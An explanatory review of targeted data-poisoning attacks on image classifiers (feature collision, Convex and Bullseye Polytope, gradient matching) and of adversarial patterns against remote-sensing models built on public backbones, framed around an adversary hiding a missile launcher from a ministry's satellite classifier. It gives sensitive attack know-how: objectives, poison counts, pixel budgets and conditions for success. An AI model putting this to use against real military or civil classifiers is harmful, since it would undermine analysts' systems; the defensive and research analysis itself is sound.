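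The head may still leave the poison misclassified, because engineers usually penalise large weights. Lehmann and colleagues train their linear head to minimise its average error plus ‖W‖²/(2Cn), where W is the head's table of weights, n is the number of training examples and C is a setting. Fitting an awkward example takes larger weights. In the worked example, fitting the poison reduces the margin from 2 to 0.77, so the weights must be 2.6 times as large to give the nearest examples the same scores as before. If C is small, the larger weights add more to the total than misclassifying the poison would. Lehmann and colleagues' software picks C according to accuracy on separate validation images, so an attacker could not easily predict its value. *Satellite Pretraining Is Not One Thing* (2026), a comparison of satellite and general backbones, sets C to 1.

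Koh and Liang expected attacks to become harder as the training set grew, but later results are mixed. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020) retested feature collision on a known frozen backbone with 512 features. The attack succeeded 2.3% of the time with 500 training images and 22% with 2,500, though the number of poisons also rose from 5 to 25. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) measured success rates of 15–35% with 500 poisons among 50,000 images. So having fewer examples than features makes a poison easy to fit but does not ensure that the model gives the target the poison's label.

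### Why retraining the backbone undoes a collision

For end-to-end training, Shafahi and colleagues trained a small version of AlexNet, an older image network, on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. They started from pretrained weights and retrained every layer. In their illustrative case, the features of one poisoned frog image overlapped those of a target airplane.

This attack failed. After retraining, the poison's features were back among the frogs, the target's were still among the airplanes, and the head's boundary had barely moved. According to the researchers, the poison had exploited flaws in the network's early layers, which retraining corrected.

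A one-feature backbone shows how this can happen. Suppose it computes s + 40n, where s measures the vehicle's shape (0 for a truck, 4 for a launcher) and n measures a faint pixel pattern that is absent from clean images. A clean truck scores 0 and a clean launcher scores 4. If the attacker adds the pattern to a truck image at a strength of 0.1, the truck scores 0 + 40 × 0.1 = 4, the same as the launcher.

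With a frozen backbone, the head receives a 4 for both the poisoned truck and the launcher, so it cannot tell them apart. If training can change the backbone, it can reduce the 40 to 0, which in effect makes the backbone ignore the pattern that made the collision possible. The poisoned truck then scores 0, the launcher still scores 4, and no clean image's score changes. The model now classifies every training example correctly without moving the boundary, so the target keeps its proper class.

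A real backbone has millions of weights and no single one to switch off, but training can still apply the same two remedies. It can move the boundary around the poison, or it can move the poison's features back among those of similar pictures. The second is often easier because the poison still looks like a frog, and the network is already learning to recognise frogs from thousands of clean pictures. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of poisoning research, accordingly lists as one assumption of collision attacks that features change little during training. In *MetaPoison*'s tests on networks trained entirely from scratch, feature collision never succeeded, whatever the number of poisons.

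The effects of methods between freezing and full retraining are harder to judge, and Shafahi and colleagues did not test LoRA or OlmoEarth's recipe. Like full retraining, LoRA can change how the early layers respond, so it might also undo a collision. OlmoEarth's recipe could be more favourable to the attacker because it first trains the head on a frozen backbone. The head may already have moved its boundary around the poison by the time the backbone starts to change. The poison would then produce little error, so further training would do little to separate its features from the target's.

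### Blending the target into the poisons

To make the attack work against end-to-end training, Shafahi and colleagues blended a faint copy of the target into each base picture before computing the collision. At 30% opacity, every pixel of the blend is 70% base and 30% target. They also used many poisons, each made from a different base picture.

About 50 such poisons made the network classify a bird as a dog in about 60% of attempts. For airplanes and frogs, the success rate was 53% with random targets and 70% with the 50 airplanes that the network had classified least confidently. Success fell with a fainter blended copy. The boundary again hardly moved, but this time the target's features shifted into the other class along with those of the poisons.

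Blending is a stronger requirement than a collision because it makes the poison and the target share image content. A collision is a match between two lists of features and holds only for the weights that produced them, whereas blended pixels stay in the image when the weights change. Suppose an early layer responds to some detail of the bird, such as the outline of its wing, with a strength of 1 for the target and 0.3 for each poison. Training on the poisons can make that detail count as evidence for "dog", which shifts the target's score more than three times as far as a poison's. The network could instead learn some other feature that distinguishes the poisons from the target, but the poisons show 50 different dogs, and the faint bird is the most obvious thing they share.

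The researchers checked this by removing one component at a time. For the airplane they examined, the attack failed when they removed the blending, removed the feature collision, or made all 50 poisons from a single base. *MetaPoison* later repeated the fine-tuning test and confirmed that the method failed without blending.

These requirements make the attack much harder. Fifty poisons were 0.1% of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, but they would be 10% of a 500-image military set. The CIFAR-10 images were also only 32 pixels wide, which makes a faint overlay hard to see. Even so, the researchers acknowledge that some poisoned frogs did not look clean, and the overlay was noticeable at 50% opacity. An analyst would be more likely to notice a faint launcher overlaid on larger images of trucks.

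Someone staging a physical scene cannot blend two photographs. For pictures that contain several objects, the researchers suggest showing the target openly in the background instead, such as an airplane flying behind a frog, though they did not test this. The military equivalent would be to park the launcher near trucks and hope that analysts label the whole scene "truck". But if a ministry crops the image to each vehicle before labelling it, the launcher would no longer be in the truck's picture.

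## Poisons for an unknown backbone: Convex Polytope and Bullseye Polytope

A single collision rarely transfers from a surrogate model to the victim's backbone because, as Zhu and colleagues explain, two images that nearly coincide in one network's features may be far apart in another's. Their attack, Convex Polytope, uses a group of poisons that surround the target. *Bullseye Polytope* (Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues, 2020) changed one part of the method, which made it much faster and somewhat more reliable.

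### Why a collision does not carry over

The backbone in the earlier example computes one feature, s + 40n, where s is 0 for a truck and 4 for a launcher, and n measures a faint pixel pattern. Suppose another laboratory trains a backbone on the same photographs from a different random start. It also learns s, because s separates the two vehicles, but it happens to respond to a different faint pattern, m, and computes s + 40m. A truck picture with the n pattern at a strength of 0.1 and no m pattern scores 4 on the first backbone, like a launcher, but 0 on the second, like any other truck.

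The attacker can compute the poison on both backbones at once. A truck picture carrying both patterns scores 4 on each backbone, and might also fool a third that responds to either pattern. Zhu and colleagues had some reason to hope for this, because earlier research had found that networks trained on the same data share some weaknesses.

The Convex Polytope paper first tried plain feature collision on a group of surrogate networks, minimizing the sum of the distances between the poison's features and the target's in each network. It divided each distance by the size of the target's features so that networks with larger feature values would not dominate the sum. But a single poison image then has to match the target's features in every surrogate, and doing so still does not ensure a match in the victim's backbone.

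### Surrounding the target

In Convex Polytope, the attacker tries to make the target's features equal a weighted average of the poisons' features, using nonnegative weights that add up to 1, so no single poison has to match the target. This places the target's features inside a convex polytope whose corners are the poisons' features.

A linear head that fits all the poisons must then give the target their label. Let w·f(x) + b be the head's "truck" score minus its "launcher" score for a picture x, and let f(t) = c₁f(x₁) + … + cₖf(xₖ) for a target t and k poisons. Because the weights add up to 1,

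w·f(t) + b = c₁(w·f(x₁) + b) + … + cₖ(w·f(xₖ) + b).

If the head classifies every poison as a truck, every bracket is positive, so the total is positive and the head classifies the target as a truck too. With more classes, the same argument applies when comparing the "truck" score with each other class's score. Zhu and colleagues also prove the converse, that if the target lies outside the polytope, some linear head classifies all the poisons as trucks but not the target.

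Suppose the target launcher has the features (4, 3) and the attacker makes two poisons, at (4, 2) and (4, 4). Each is one unit from the target, ten times as far as the colliding poison at (4, 2.9) in the earlier example. The target is halfway between them, so any straight boundary that puts both poisons on the truck side puts the target there too. Since neither poison has to resemble the launcher closely, each can stay closer to an ordinary truck. That might also help someone staging physical scenes, who needs the analyst to label each one "truck".

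The drawback is that the poisons work as a set. If no sensor photographs the poison at (4, 2), the one at (4, 4) is a rather distant neighbour of the target. Han and colleagues saw a similar effect when they filtered Bullseye Polytope poisons out of a collection of small photographs. Removing about half of the 250 poisons reduced the attack's successes from 6 in 20 attempts to 2 in 20.

For several surrogates, with features f₁, f₂ and so on, the attacker looks for the poisons that minimise

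½ Σᵢ ‖fᵢ(t) − Σⱼ cᵢⱼ fᵢ(xⱼ)‖² / ‖fᵢ(t)‖²,

while keeping every pixel within a fixed distance of its original value. The weights cᵢⱼ can differ between surrogates, so the target may sit in a different part of the polytope in each one. The program alternates between finding the best weights for the current pictures and adjusting the pictures slightly. At each step it also switches off a random selection of units in every surrogate, a technique called dropout. One stored network can then stand in for many slightly different ones.

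On the victim's backbone, the target will rarely be exactly inside the polytope, because five poisons span at most four dimensions, while a ResNet-18, a common small network, produces 512 features. In practice, the target only has to be close enough to some point in the polytope. This leaves more room for error than a collision, where the target has to be close to a single poison.

### Aiming for the centre

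Aghakhani and colleagues noticed that Convex Polytope does not move the target further in once it reaches the polytope's edge. In the example, a target at (4, 3.95) satisfies the objective as well as one at (4, 3). But if the victim's backbone places it 0.1 higher relative to the poisons, it falls outside the polytope and the guarantee no longer holds. A target in the middle has a full unit of room in either direction.

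Bullseye Polytope therefore sets every weight to 1/k and minimises the distance between the target's features and the average of the poisons' features. The distance reaches zero only when the target is at their centre.

Convex Polytope's weights were quite uneven. Their entropy, a measure of how evenly they are spread, averaged about 1.70 bits, compared with 2.32 for five equal weights. About three equally weighted poisons would give the same entropy. Aghakhani and colleagues tried nine other sets of fixed weights to check that the benefit came from centring and not just from fixing the weights in advance. The more even sets generally did better, especially on architectures missing from the surrogates.

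Equal weights may also help when the head misfits a poison. The proof assumes that the head fits every poison, but in one set of tests the victims classified only 84% of the poisons according to their labels. A misfitted poison with a weight of 0.2 harms the attack less than one with a weight of 0.6.

The search for weights also took up most of the computing time. Making five poisons on one graphics card took 1,002 minutes, and the search accounted for about 15 hours of that. Without it, a full run took 47 minutes. For ten poisons and a shorter run, dropping the search cut the time from 603 minutes to 7. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) left Convex Polytope out of its tests because a single attack took over an hour, compared with 100 seconds for Bullseye Polytope. For a single launcher, a state could easily run either method.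 The faster one would matter more if the state wanted to protect many vehicles or try out many possible scenes before staging one.

### Frozen backbones with unknown weights

Both teams ran their main tests on CIFAR-10. Zhu and colleagues pretrained all the networks on 48,000 of its photographs. They then froze each victim's backbone and trained a head on 500 other photographs, 50 from each class. Five of the 50 ship photographs were poisons, meant to make the victim classify a particular frog as a ship. Each pixel value in a poison could differ from the original by up to 25.5 on a scale of 255. The researchers repeated the attack for 50 frogs.

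The attacker had 18 surrogates, three from each of six architectures. Six of the eight victims shared an architecture with some of the surrogates but had different weights. The other two, a ResNet-18 and a DenseNet121, had architectures the attacker had not used.

Feature collision on the group of surrogates never succeeded more than half the time against any victim, while Convex Polytope came close to or exceeded 50% against most of them. When Aghakhani and colleagues repeated the test with shorter runs, Convex Polytope succeeded 37.25% of the time on average across all eight victims, and Bullseye Polytope 42.5%. A slower version of Bullseye Polytope, which averages three random dropout draws at each step, reached 47.25%. Centring therefore helps by only a few points against a frozen backbone.

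Results also depended on the two classes. Aghakhani and colleagues tested the slower version on all 90 pairs of classes, with five targets per pair, and it succeeded 40.83% of the time on average. The success rate was 58% when the attacker wanted the target classified as a truck but only 16% when the attacker wanted an airplane. Frogs were misclassified as ships in 35 of 40 attempts, while ships were never misclassified as frogs. Five targets are too few to judge a single pair, however, and the success rate for frogs into ships was only 47.25% when 50 frogs were tested. An adversary trying to hide one launcher could do much better or much worse than the average.

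### Victims that retrain the backbone

Zhu and colleagues' original method almost always failed when the victims fine-tuned the whole network. It never succeeded against a ResNet-50, even though the surrogates included that architecture. It did best against a ResNet-18, which was not among the surrogates. The researchers suggest that the more capable ResNet-50 learned to tell the frog from the poisoned ships despite the poisons.

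They then required the poisons to surround the target at several depths in the network, not just in the final features. With this change, the attack succeeded more than 60% of the time against each of the four victims whose architecture was among the surrogates. It still did very poorly against GoogLeNet, whose design differs more from the surrogates'.

Bullseye Polytope improved on Convex Polytope more here than with frozen backbones. Aghakhani and colleagues report average success rates 18.25 percentage points higher for the basic version and 26.75 points higher for the slower one. The slower version still took only 98 minutes per attack, compared with 1,180 for Convex Polytope. None of the methods transferred to GoogLeNet, but on the other three unfamiliar architectures the gains were about 18 points for the basic version and 24 for the slower one.

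So a ministry cannot rely on end-to-end fine-tuning alone to undo a poison, even though fine-tuning did so in Shafahi and colleagues' test of a single collision. The two experiments differ in more than the attack, though. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned their victim models in small steps on only 500 pictures, similar to the pretraining pictures, so the models' features may not have changed much. A ministry adapting a backbone to a new sensor might change them much more.

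### Number of poisons, size of the changes and angle of view

Aghakhani and colleagues varied the number of poisons in the 500-image set, again with frozen backbones. Bullseye Polytope succeeded 28% of the time with three poisons, 42.5% with five, 49.5% with seven and 57.75% with ten. The extra poisons made it more likely that poisons near the target would outnumber genuine frogs, but they did not bring the target noticeably closer to the centre. Most failures occurred because the training set contained clean frogs with features very close to the target's. A ministry with many real pictures of the launcher, taken under similar conditions, would have some protection for the same reason.

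Allowing larger pixel changes raised the success rate only up to a point. With five poisons, the rate was 4.5% when pixel values could change by about 2.6, 33% at about 7.7 and 40.43% at about 12.8. It stayed near 40% even when the limit rose to 76.5. In Shafahi and colleagues' dog and fish test, where the attacker knew the backbone, changes of at most 2 were enough. Their pictures were much larger, which gave the attacker more pixels to change, but an attacker who relies on surrogates probably also has to make more visible changes. Aghakhani and colleagues acknowledge that their poisons contain noticeable noise at the usual limit of 25.5.

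Bullseye Polytope also tested whether a poison could work for an object seen from different sides, using 360-degree photographs of 14 cars that the networks already recognised in more than 90% of views. The attacker replaced the target's features with their average over several views, aiming to make the victim model classify the car as a frog. With five views and a frozen backbone, the attack still needed only five poisons and succeeded on 49.56% of the views it had not used, over 16 percentage points better than with one view. With end-to-end fine-tuning, using five views raised the slower version's success rate by 12 percentage points.

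However, the researchers had shrunk the photographs from 376 × 250 pixels to 32 × 32, which removes much of the detail that changes with the angle.

### What the exact weights are worth

The clearest evidence on this comes from a test that Aghakhani and colleagues adapted from Schwarzschild and colleagues. The attacker had only one network, a ResNet-18 pretrained on CIFAR-100, which is similar to CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. The victim froze its backbone and trained a head on 2,500 CIFAR-10 pictures, including 25 poisons. The table's first three rows come from this test, and the last two come from the tests with 18 surrogates. All the figures are for Bullseye Polytope.

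| What the attacker has | Poisons | Largest pixel change (of 255) | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The victim's exact backbone | 25 of 2,500 | 8 | 85% |
| One network with the victim's architecture but different weights | 25 of 2,500 | 8 | 10% |
| One network with a different architecture | 25 of 2,500 | 8 | 6–9% |
| 18 networks pretrained on the same images as the victim | 5 of 500 | 25.5 | 42.5% |
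| 18 networks pretrained on other images from the same collection | 5 of 500 | 25.5 | 20–25% |

For an attacker with a single surrogate, almost all the benefit of knowing the backbone comes from knowing its weights. Success rates with and without knowledge of the architecture differed by only a few points, which could easily be chance in about 100 attempts. Some of the successes on unknown backbones may be mistakes the head would have made without poisoning. By contrast, when Han and colleagues gave the attacker the exact backbone, Bullseye Polytope succeeded in at least 19 of 20 attempts at each of three limits on pixel changes.

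Having many surrogates seems to recover part of what the attacker loses, but the table does not show how much, because the tests with 18 surrogates also allowed pixel changes three times as large. The training settings also favour the attacker. Zhu and colleagues deliberately chose settings that made the victim fit its 500 pictures, including the poisons, very closely, and Aghakhani and colleagues mostly kept those settings.

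The last row is the most relevant to a private backbone, because the attacker's and victim's networks shared no pretraining images. Convex Polytope did about as well there as Bullseye Polytope. The networks in that test were pretrained on only half as many images as in the main test, which may explain some of the drop. The attacker's and victim's images were also still very similar, because they came from the same collection of ten classes. A backbone trained on secret military imagery would probably differ more from anything an adversary could build, so poisons might transfer to it less often.

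All these success rates come from tests on convolutional networks, an older type that looks for local patterns in an image, using pictures 32 pixels wide. Prithvi and DINOv3's largest satellite version are vision transformers and are far larger. Zhu and colleagues found that poisons made without any shared pretraining images transferred better to their larger networks, probably because the larger networks fitted their training sets more closely. But even their largest networks were small by current standards, so the trend may not hold for a foundation model.

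Neither team tested poisons designed against a large set of surrogates that included the victim's exact weights, though this is the situation a public backbone is most likely to create. If an adversary designed poisons against a whole set of public backbones, as Goldblum and colleagues suggest, the set might include the one the ministry used. If the ministry froze that backbone, the success rate might be well above the 42.5% in the table, but it might fall short of 85% because the same poisons would also have to work against all the other networks.

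The two papers also don't test a victim that fine-tunes the same pretrained weights the attacker uses. The fine-tuned backbone would differ from the public one, but would be far more similar to it than two networks trained from separate random starts are to each other. The success rate could be anywhere between the 85% for identical weights and the 10% for unrelated ones, depending on how much fine-tuning changes the features.

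## Where feature collision fails: the unified benchmark and its 2026 successor

Published success rates for poisoning attacks come from experiments with different networks, training methods and limits on pixel changes, so comparing them directly can mislead. Schwarzschild and colleagues note, for example, that the Convex Polytope paper capped the pixel changes in its own attack but only penalised large changes in the feature collision attack. They rebuilt the published attacks in one framework, varied the conditions, and tested six attacks under common rules. Most of their figures are averages over 100 trials, each with a random target and random classes. At that sample size, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of 5 percentage points, so a gap of a few points may be due to chance.

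### Changing the original conditions

In setups close to the original experiments, feature collision succeeded 92% of the time and Convex Polytope 88%. Both setups favoured the attacker, because the attacker knew the victim's weights and the victim fine-tuned on images already used to pretrain the backbone. For feature collision, the attacker made 50 poisons with a faint overlay of the target, and the victim retrained every layer of a small AlexNet in very small steps. For Convex Polytope, the attacker made five poisons, and the victim froze a ResNet-18 and trained a head on 500 images.

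| Change to the original setup | Feature collision | Convex Polytope |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 88% |
| Augmented pretraining with the Adam optimiser | 42% | 37% |
| Augmented pretraining with the SGD optimiser | 51% | 19% |
| ResNet-18 as the victim | 4% | 88% (already used) |
| Pixel values change by at most 8 of 255 | 7% | 80% |
| Backbone pretrained on different pictures (CIFAR-100) | 16% | 100% |
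| Victim's architecture unknown to the attacker | 4% | 16% |
| Target picture mirrored at use | 7% | 40% |

Data augmentation means training on randomly cropped or mirrored copies of each picture. Engineers use it to make models more accurate, and in these tests it raised ResNet-18's accuracy on clean pictures from 87% to 95%. A ministry would therefore probably use it even without considering poisoning. A network trained on many shifted copies probably relies less on the faint, fixed-position pixel patterns that make up a digital poison.

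The optimiser is the rule that turns the network's errors into changes in its weights. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) applies one step size to all the weights, while Adam adapts the step for each. Schwarzschild and colleagues conclude that networks trained with SGD are much harder to poison, but their figures support this only for the Convex Polytope attack. Its success rate fell from 37% with Adam to 19% with SGD, though the paper's appendix gives the SGD figure as 12%. Feature collision succeeded slightly more often with SGD, but the difference could be due to chance.

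Architecture mattered far more to feature collision. Its success rate fell from 92% on AlexNet to 4% on ResNet-18, a deeper and much more common network. The rate was also 4% when the attacker computed the poisons on AlexNet and the victim used ResNet-18, so knowing the victim's architecture seems to have given the attacker no advantage in this setup.

The limit on pixel changes also hurt feature collision more. Without a firm limit, the attack had made one picture of a cat unrecognisable, so an honest labeller would not be able to label it correctly. In the tests by Han and colleagues, the attack's success rate rose from 15% to 35% as the limit increased from 8 to 22.

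The test with different pretraining images is closest to the situation of the ministry, which would also be adapting a backbone to a new task. Convex Polytope succeeded every time in this test. A backbone that has never learned to separate the new classes probably leaves them less distinct, which makes a wrong label easier to fit. Feature collision succeeded 16% of the time. Its earlier 92% was on AlexNet, while this test used ResNet-18, on which it had previously succeeded only 4% of the time, so the new task may not have made the collision any harder.

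Mirroring the target is a mild version of photographing a launcher from an unexpected side. The researchers could not take new photographs of the objects in CIFAR-10, so they used mirrored images to get an upper limit on how well the attacks would work under larger changes.

### The same percentage of a larger dataset

Researchers usually describe the amount of data an attacker can poison as a percentage of the training set. Schwarzschild and colleagues kept it at 1% while enlarging the dataset from 500 images to 50,000, which raised the number of poisons from 5 to 500. In the original setups, feature collision's success rate rose from 46% to 78%, while Convex Polytope's fell from 100% to 26%. Under the benchmark's stricter rules, feature collision's success rate showed no clear trend above 500 images, varying between 10% and 23%. Convex Polytope's peaked at 33% with 2,500 images and fell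 to 4% with 50,000.

Saying that an attacker needs to poison 1% of the data therefore means little without the size of the dataset. The poisons' share of their own class may be more informative. With ten equal classes, 1% of all the pictures is 10% of one class. If a ministry had 50 labelled pictures of trucks, the attacker would need five of them to be staged to reach that share.

### Results under common rules

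The benchmark's main test uses a frozen ResNet-18, 25 poisons among 2,500 CIFAR-10 pictures and pixel changes of at most 8. The victim augments all the pictures. To test the case where the attacker doesn't know the victim's backbone, the researchers used the same poisons against two other architectures.

They repeated the test on TinyImageNet, which has somewhat larger pictures in 200 classes. The backbone was pretrained on half of the classes, and the victim trained a head on the other half, with 250 poisons in the training data. In the tests from scratch, the victim started from random weights and trained the whole network on the full dataset. The table gives success rates in per cent.

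| Attack | CIFAR-10, known backbone | CIFAR-10, unknown backbone | CIFAR-10, from scratch | TinyImageNet, known backbone | TinyImageNet, unknown backbone | TinyImageNet, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22 | 7 | 1.3 | 49 | 2 | 4 |
| Convex Polytope | 33 | 7 | 0.7 | 14 | 1 | 0 |
| Bullseye Polytope | 85 | 8.5 | 2.3 | 100 | 10.5 | 44 |
| Gradient matching | Not tested | Not tested | 26 | Not tested | Not tested | 32 |
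| Clean-label backdoor | 5 | 6.5 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 10 | 9.5 | 2.7 | 3 | 0.5 | 0 |

The paper's appendix gives lower CIFAR-10 figures for a known backbone, 16% for feature collision and 24% for Convex Polytope. But Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues repeat the table's figures on the benchmark's official results page.

Bullseye Polytope did best on both known backbones by a wide margin, even though the victim used augmentation and the attacker could make only small pixel changes. No attack succeeded more than 10.5% of the time on an unknown backbone. The two backdoor attacks did badly throughout, even though they have the advantage of adding a patch to the target picture.

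In the TinyImageNet test, the 250 poisons amount to half of a 500-picture class, compared with a tenth of a class in the CIFAR-10 test. The TinyImageNet results are therefore not evidence that larger pictures are easier to poison.

### Training from scratch

Feature collision and the polytope methods rely on features that already exist, but a victim who trains from random weights has no settled features when the attacker makes the poisons. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) therefore matches gradients instead. A gradient lists how the network's error changes with each weight, and training uses it to adjust the weights. The attacker calculates the gradient g that would teach a network to give the target the wrong label, then alters the poisons until their combined gradient h points in nearly the same direction, by minimising 1 − (g·h)/(‖g‖‖h‖). Training on the correctly labelled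 poisons then also pushes the victim's network towards misclassifying the target. The calculation covers every layer and needs only one trained network. With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, gradient matching succeeded 90% of the time against a ResNet-18 trained from scratch. In the same framework, Bullseye Polytope's objective succeeded 3.75% of the time and feature collision's 1.25%.

### Hard and easy targets

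An average success rate can hide large differences between targets. Xu and colleagues examined these differences in the September 2026 version of a study they first presented in 2025 as *Not All Samples Are Equal*. They used gradient matching to attack 100 pictures of airplanes, trying to get each one misclassified as each of the other nine classes, and trained eight networks for every attack. The average success rate was 79%, but 59% of the attacks worked on all eight networks and 17% worked less than 40% of the time.

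The researchers suspected that a picture is harder to poison if clean networks classify it correctly throughout training. To measure this, they train M networks without poisons, each from a different random start, and check the target after each of N passes through the data. The score, which they call ergodic prediction accuracy, is the share of correct answers:

EPA = (1/MN) Σₘ Σₙ 1[fₘₙ(x) = y]

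Here fₘₙ(x) is the answer that network m gives for picture x after pass n, y is the correct class, and the bracket equals 1 if they match and 0 if not. The CIFAR-10 calculation used 100 networks and 40 passes, or 4,000 checks per picture. A picture classified correctly in 3,960 of them scores 0.99 and should be hard to poison, while one that scores 0.70 should be easier. For frozen backbones, where the answers vary less, the score is the model's average confidence in the correct class instead of the share of correct answers.

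They then attacked the highest- and lowest-scoring targets under nearly the same conditions as the benchmark's main test, with a known frozen ResNet-18, 250 pictures per class and 1% of the data poisoned.

| Attack | Hard targets | Easy targets |
|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 1.2% | 28.4% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 49.8% | 94.7% |

All 100 clean models classified every target correctly at the end of training, so the high success rates for easy targets do not simply reflect mistakes the models would have made anyway. On hard targets, feature collision usually fell far short, raising the model's confidence in the attacker's class by an average of 4 percentage points, compared with 48 for Bullseye Polytope.

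A trained model's high confidence in classifying a picture does not mean the picture is hard to poison. In a gradient-matching test with airplanes, the clean model was almost 100% confident on both a group of high-scoring pictures and a group of lower-scoring ones, but the attack succeeded on 47% of the first group and 91% of the second. Adding more poisons did not remove the difference. In another test, raising the poisoned share from 1% to 5% increased success on hard targets only from 64% to 73%, while a share of 0.1% produced 70% success on easy ones.

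The score is better at separating extremes than at ranking ordinary pictures. Across 200 randomly chosen airplanes, its correlation with attack success was −0.51 for Bullseye Polytope and only −0.14 for gradient matching. It also failed on TinyImageNet, where gradient matching sometimes did worst on the pictures predicted to be easiest. Xu and colleagues attribute this failure to having only 500 training pictures per class, which made the networks' outputs erratic. Many military datasets would be smaller still. But the score worked with 250 pictures per class when the backbone was frozen, so the shortage may matter mainly for networks trained from scratch.

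Their second measure, poisoning distance, also takes account of the class the attacker wants. It starts from a clean model's weights, w, and the gradient g of its error when the target x carries the attacker's label p. The distance is the smallest single step that changes the answer to p:

δ = min{η > 0 : f(x; w − ηg) = p}

For pictures of ships, the average distance to the easiest class was 0.085, and gradient matching succeeded 93% of the time. The distance to the hardest class was 0.119, and the success rate was 67%. But for horses, the easier class had the larger distance. Xu and colleagues suggest using the measure to assess how vulnerable particular data is on a foundation model. Using it on a public Earth-observation model would first require training a classification head, because a bare backbone has no classes.

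### How much the exact weights help each attack

With few poisons, knowing the backbone helps the polytope methods more than the original feature collision attack. In the CIFAR-10 benchmark, it raised feature collision's success rate by 15 percentage points, Convex Polytope's by 26 and Bullseye Polytope's by more than 76. The gains are similar when the attacker already knows the architecture and learns the exact weights. Using poisons shared by the benchmark's creators, Aghakhani and colleagues found that the three attacks had success rates of 6%, 7% and 10% on a ResNet-18 with different weights, so knowing the exact weights added 16, 26 and 75 points.

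Bullseye Polytope probably gains most from exact weights, because its guarantee depends on where the target lies among the poisons and exact weights let the attacker put it at their centre. A small pixel budget may be too small to make each poison closely match the target, as feature collision requires, but large enough to surround the target with poisons. This would also explain the wide gap between the two attacks in Han and colleagues' tests.

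The order can reverse with more poisons. Schwarzschild and colleagues kept the CIFAR-10 training set at 2,500 images and raised the number of poisons.

| Poisons | Share of their class | Feature collision, unknown → known backbone | Convex Polytope, unknown → known backbone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20% | 7% → 23% | 8% → 24% |
| 100 | 40% | 5% → 59% | 2.5% → 38% |
| 250 | 100% | 17% → 93% | 5% → 49% |

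Knowing the backbone helped both attacks equally with 50 poisons, but with 250 it added 76 points for feature collision and 44 for Convex Polytope. Feature collision also gained more on TinyImageNet, where the poisons made up half of their class. One likely reason is that every colliding poison puts another wrong label close to the target, whereas Convex Polytope can give an extra poison a weight of zero, so that it doesn't help surround the target.

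Exact weights clearly help Bullseye Polytope, but they help Convex Polytope more than they help feature collision only when there are few poisons. The attack in the last row is also unrealistic. The training set had 250 pictures per class, so the attacker had altered every picture in one class. A ministry that collects its own images might include a few staged trucks, but an adversary is very unlikely to be able to stage all of them.

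Shafahi and colleagues' original result is harder to dismiss, because the benchmark did not repeat their test. Feature collision with a single poisoned image succeeded every time against an InceptionV3 network that the attacker knew. The network's input images have nearly 90 times as many pixels as CIFAR-10 images, which gave the attacker more to alter. The network had also learned to recognise dogs and fish in pretraining, and it had only two classes to separate. Satellite image tiles are often closer in size to InceptionV3's images than to CIFAR-10's, so feature collision on a frozen Earth-observation backbone could do much better than the benchmark's 22%.

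### Which causes of failure a public backbone removes

Public weights remove the problem of an unknown backbone if the ministry uses the same release and leaves it frozen. An attacker can also partly overcome this problem without the weights. Aghakhani and colleagues computed poisons on 18 surrogate models and reached a 75% success rate on unknown backbones with 25 poisons among 500 pictures. Schwarzschild and colleagues computed feature collisions on several architectures at once and reached 69% on unknown backbones with 250 poisons among 2,500. But the poisons made up half of their class in the first case and all of it in the second, and an attacker needs far fewer with a public backbone.

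Augmentation hinders the attack whichever backbone the ministry chooses, but the attacker can compensate for it. In Geiping and colleagues' tests, gradient matching succeeded every time when the victim used no augmentation and 32.5% of the time when the victim did. The success rate against augmentation rose to 91.25% when the attacker also applied random shifts, crops and mirroring while computing the poisons. A ministry that stores each picture's features to save computation might lose the protection of augmentation, because the head would never train on newly cropped or mirrored copies.

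End-to-end training can defeat a poison even if the attacker has the exact starting weights. Feature collision's success rates in this situation, measured on AlexNet and ResNet-18, range from 4% to 92%. The 92% result required a small network, very small training steps and pictures the network had already seen. A ministry adapting a large backbone to a new sensor would meet none of these conditions. The benchmark leaves open how well Bullseye Polytope would do in the same situation.

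The ministry's own correctly labelled pictures of launchers also protect it, even when the weights are public. This protection is weakest for a new type of launcher. Aghakhani and colleagues point out that an attacker may want to smuggle in an object that belongs to none of the model's classes, and such an object has no correctly labelled neighbours.

Some targets also remain hard to attack, but public weights may help an adversary avoid them. The adversary could train many heads on the public backbone using its own labelled pictures and check how consistently they classify each launcher from each likely angle. The results would be only approximate, because the ministry's labelled pictures would differ. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures could help attackers choose easy targets, but they consider the added risk small because attackers could already find such targets by trial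 and error. The ministry could run the same check on its own pictures of launchers, but it would not have pictures of a vehicle the adversary has not yet revealed.

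## Remote-sensing classifiers attacked through their public starting models

The poisoning experiments described so far used everyday photographs. For aerial images, the closest test of a shared public backbone used adversarial examples, which alter the images given to a trained model rather than its training data. In *On the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Transfer Learning in Remote Sensing*, Bai, Tian and colleagues (2025) used public networks to compute changes to images, then applied those changes to attack aerial-scene classifiers built from the same networks. Their attacker knows which public network the victim started from, but has none of the victim's images and does not know the victim's classes.

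### Driving a feature to an extreme value

A neuron is a unit of a network that outputs a single number, and the outputs of a backbone's last neurons are its features. Bai and colleagues picked one neuron at random and searched for a faint pattern that, when added to a picture, raises that neuron's output far above normal. They ran the search on 5,000 ImageNet photographs, so one pattern had to work on many pictures. They then added the same pattern to aerial images.

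This can cause errors even in a head the attacker has never seen. Suppose the head computes its "forest" score as 3a and its "harbour" score as 0.5a + 2b, where a and b are two of the backbone's features. A picture of a forest with a = 1 and b = 0.2 scores 3 for forest and 0.9 for harbour. If the pattern raises b to 2, the harbour score becomes 4.5 and the model labels the picture "harbour". The attacker does not need to know that this head links b with harbours, because an extreme b will favour some class in almost any head that uses it, and with 20 or 30 classes, that class will usually be wrong.

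The method is dependable when the backbone is frozen, because the victim then computes b with the same weights as the attacker. On ResNet50, the pattern raised the chosen neuron's value in the aerial classifier much as it had in the public network, while the other neurons changed relatively little. Aiming for a higher neuron value did not always do more damage. One classifier's accuracy fell to 5% when the researchers aimed for a moderately extreme value, but only to 18% with the highest value they tried.

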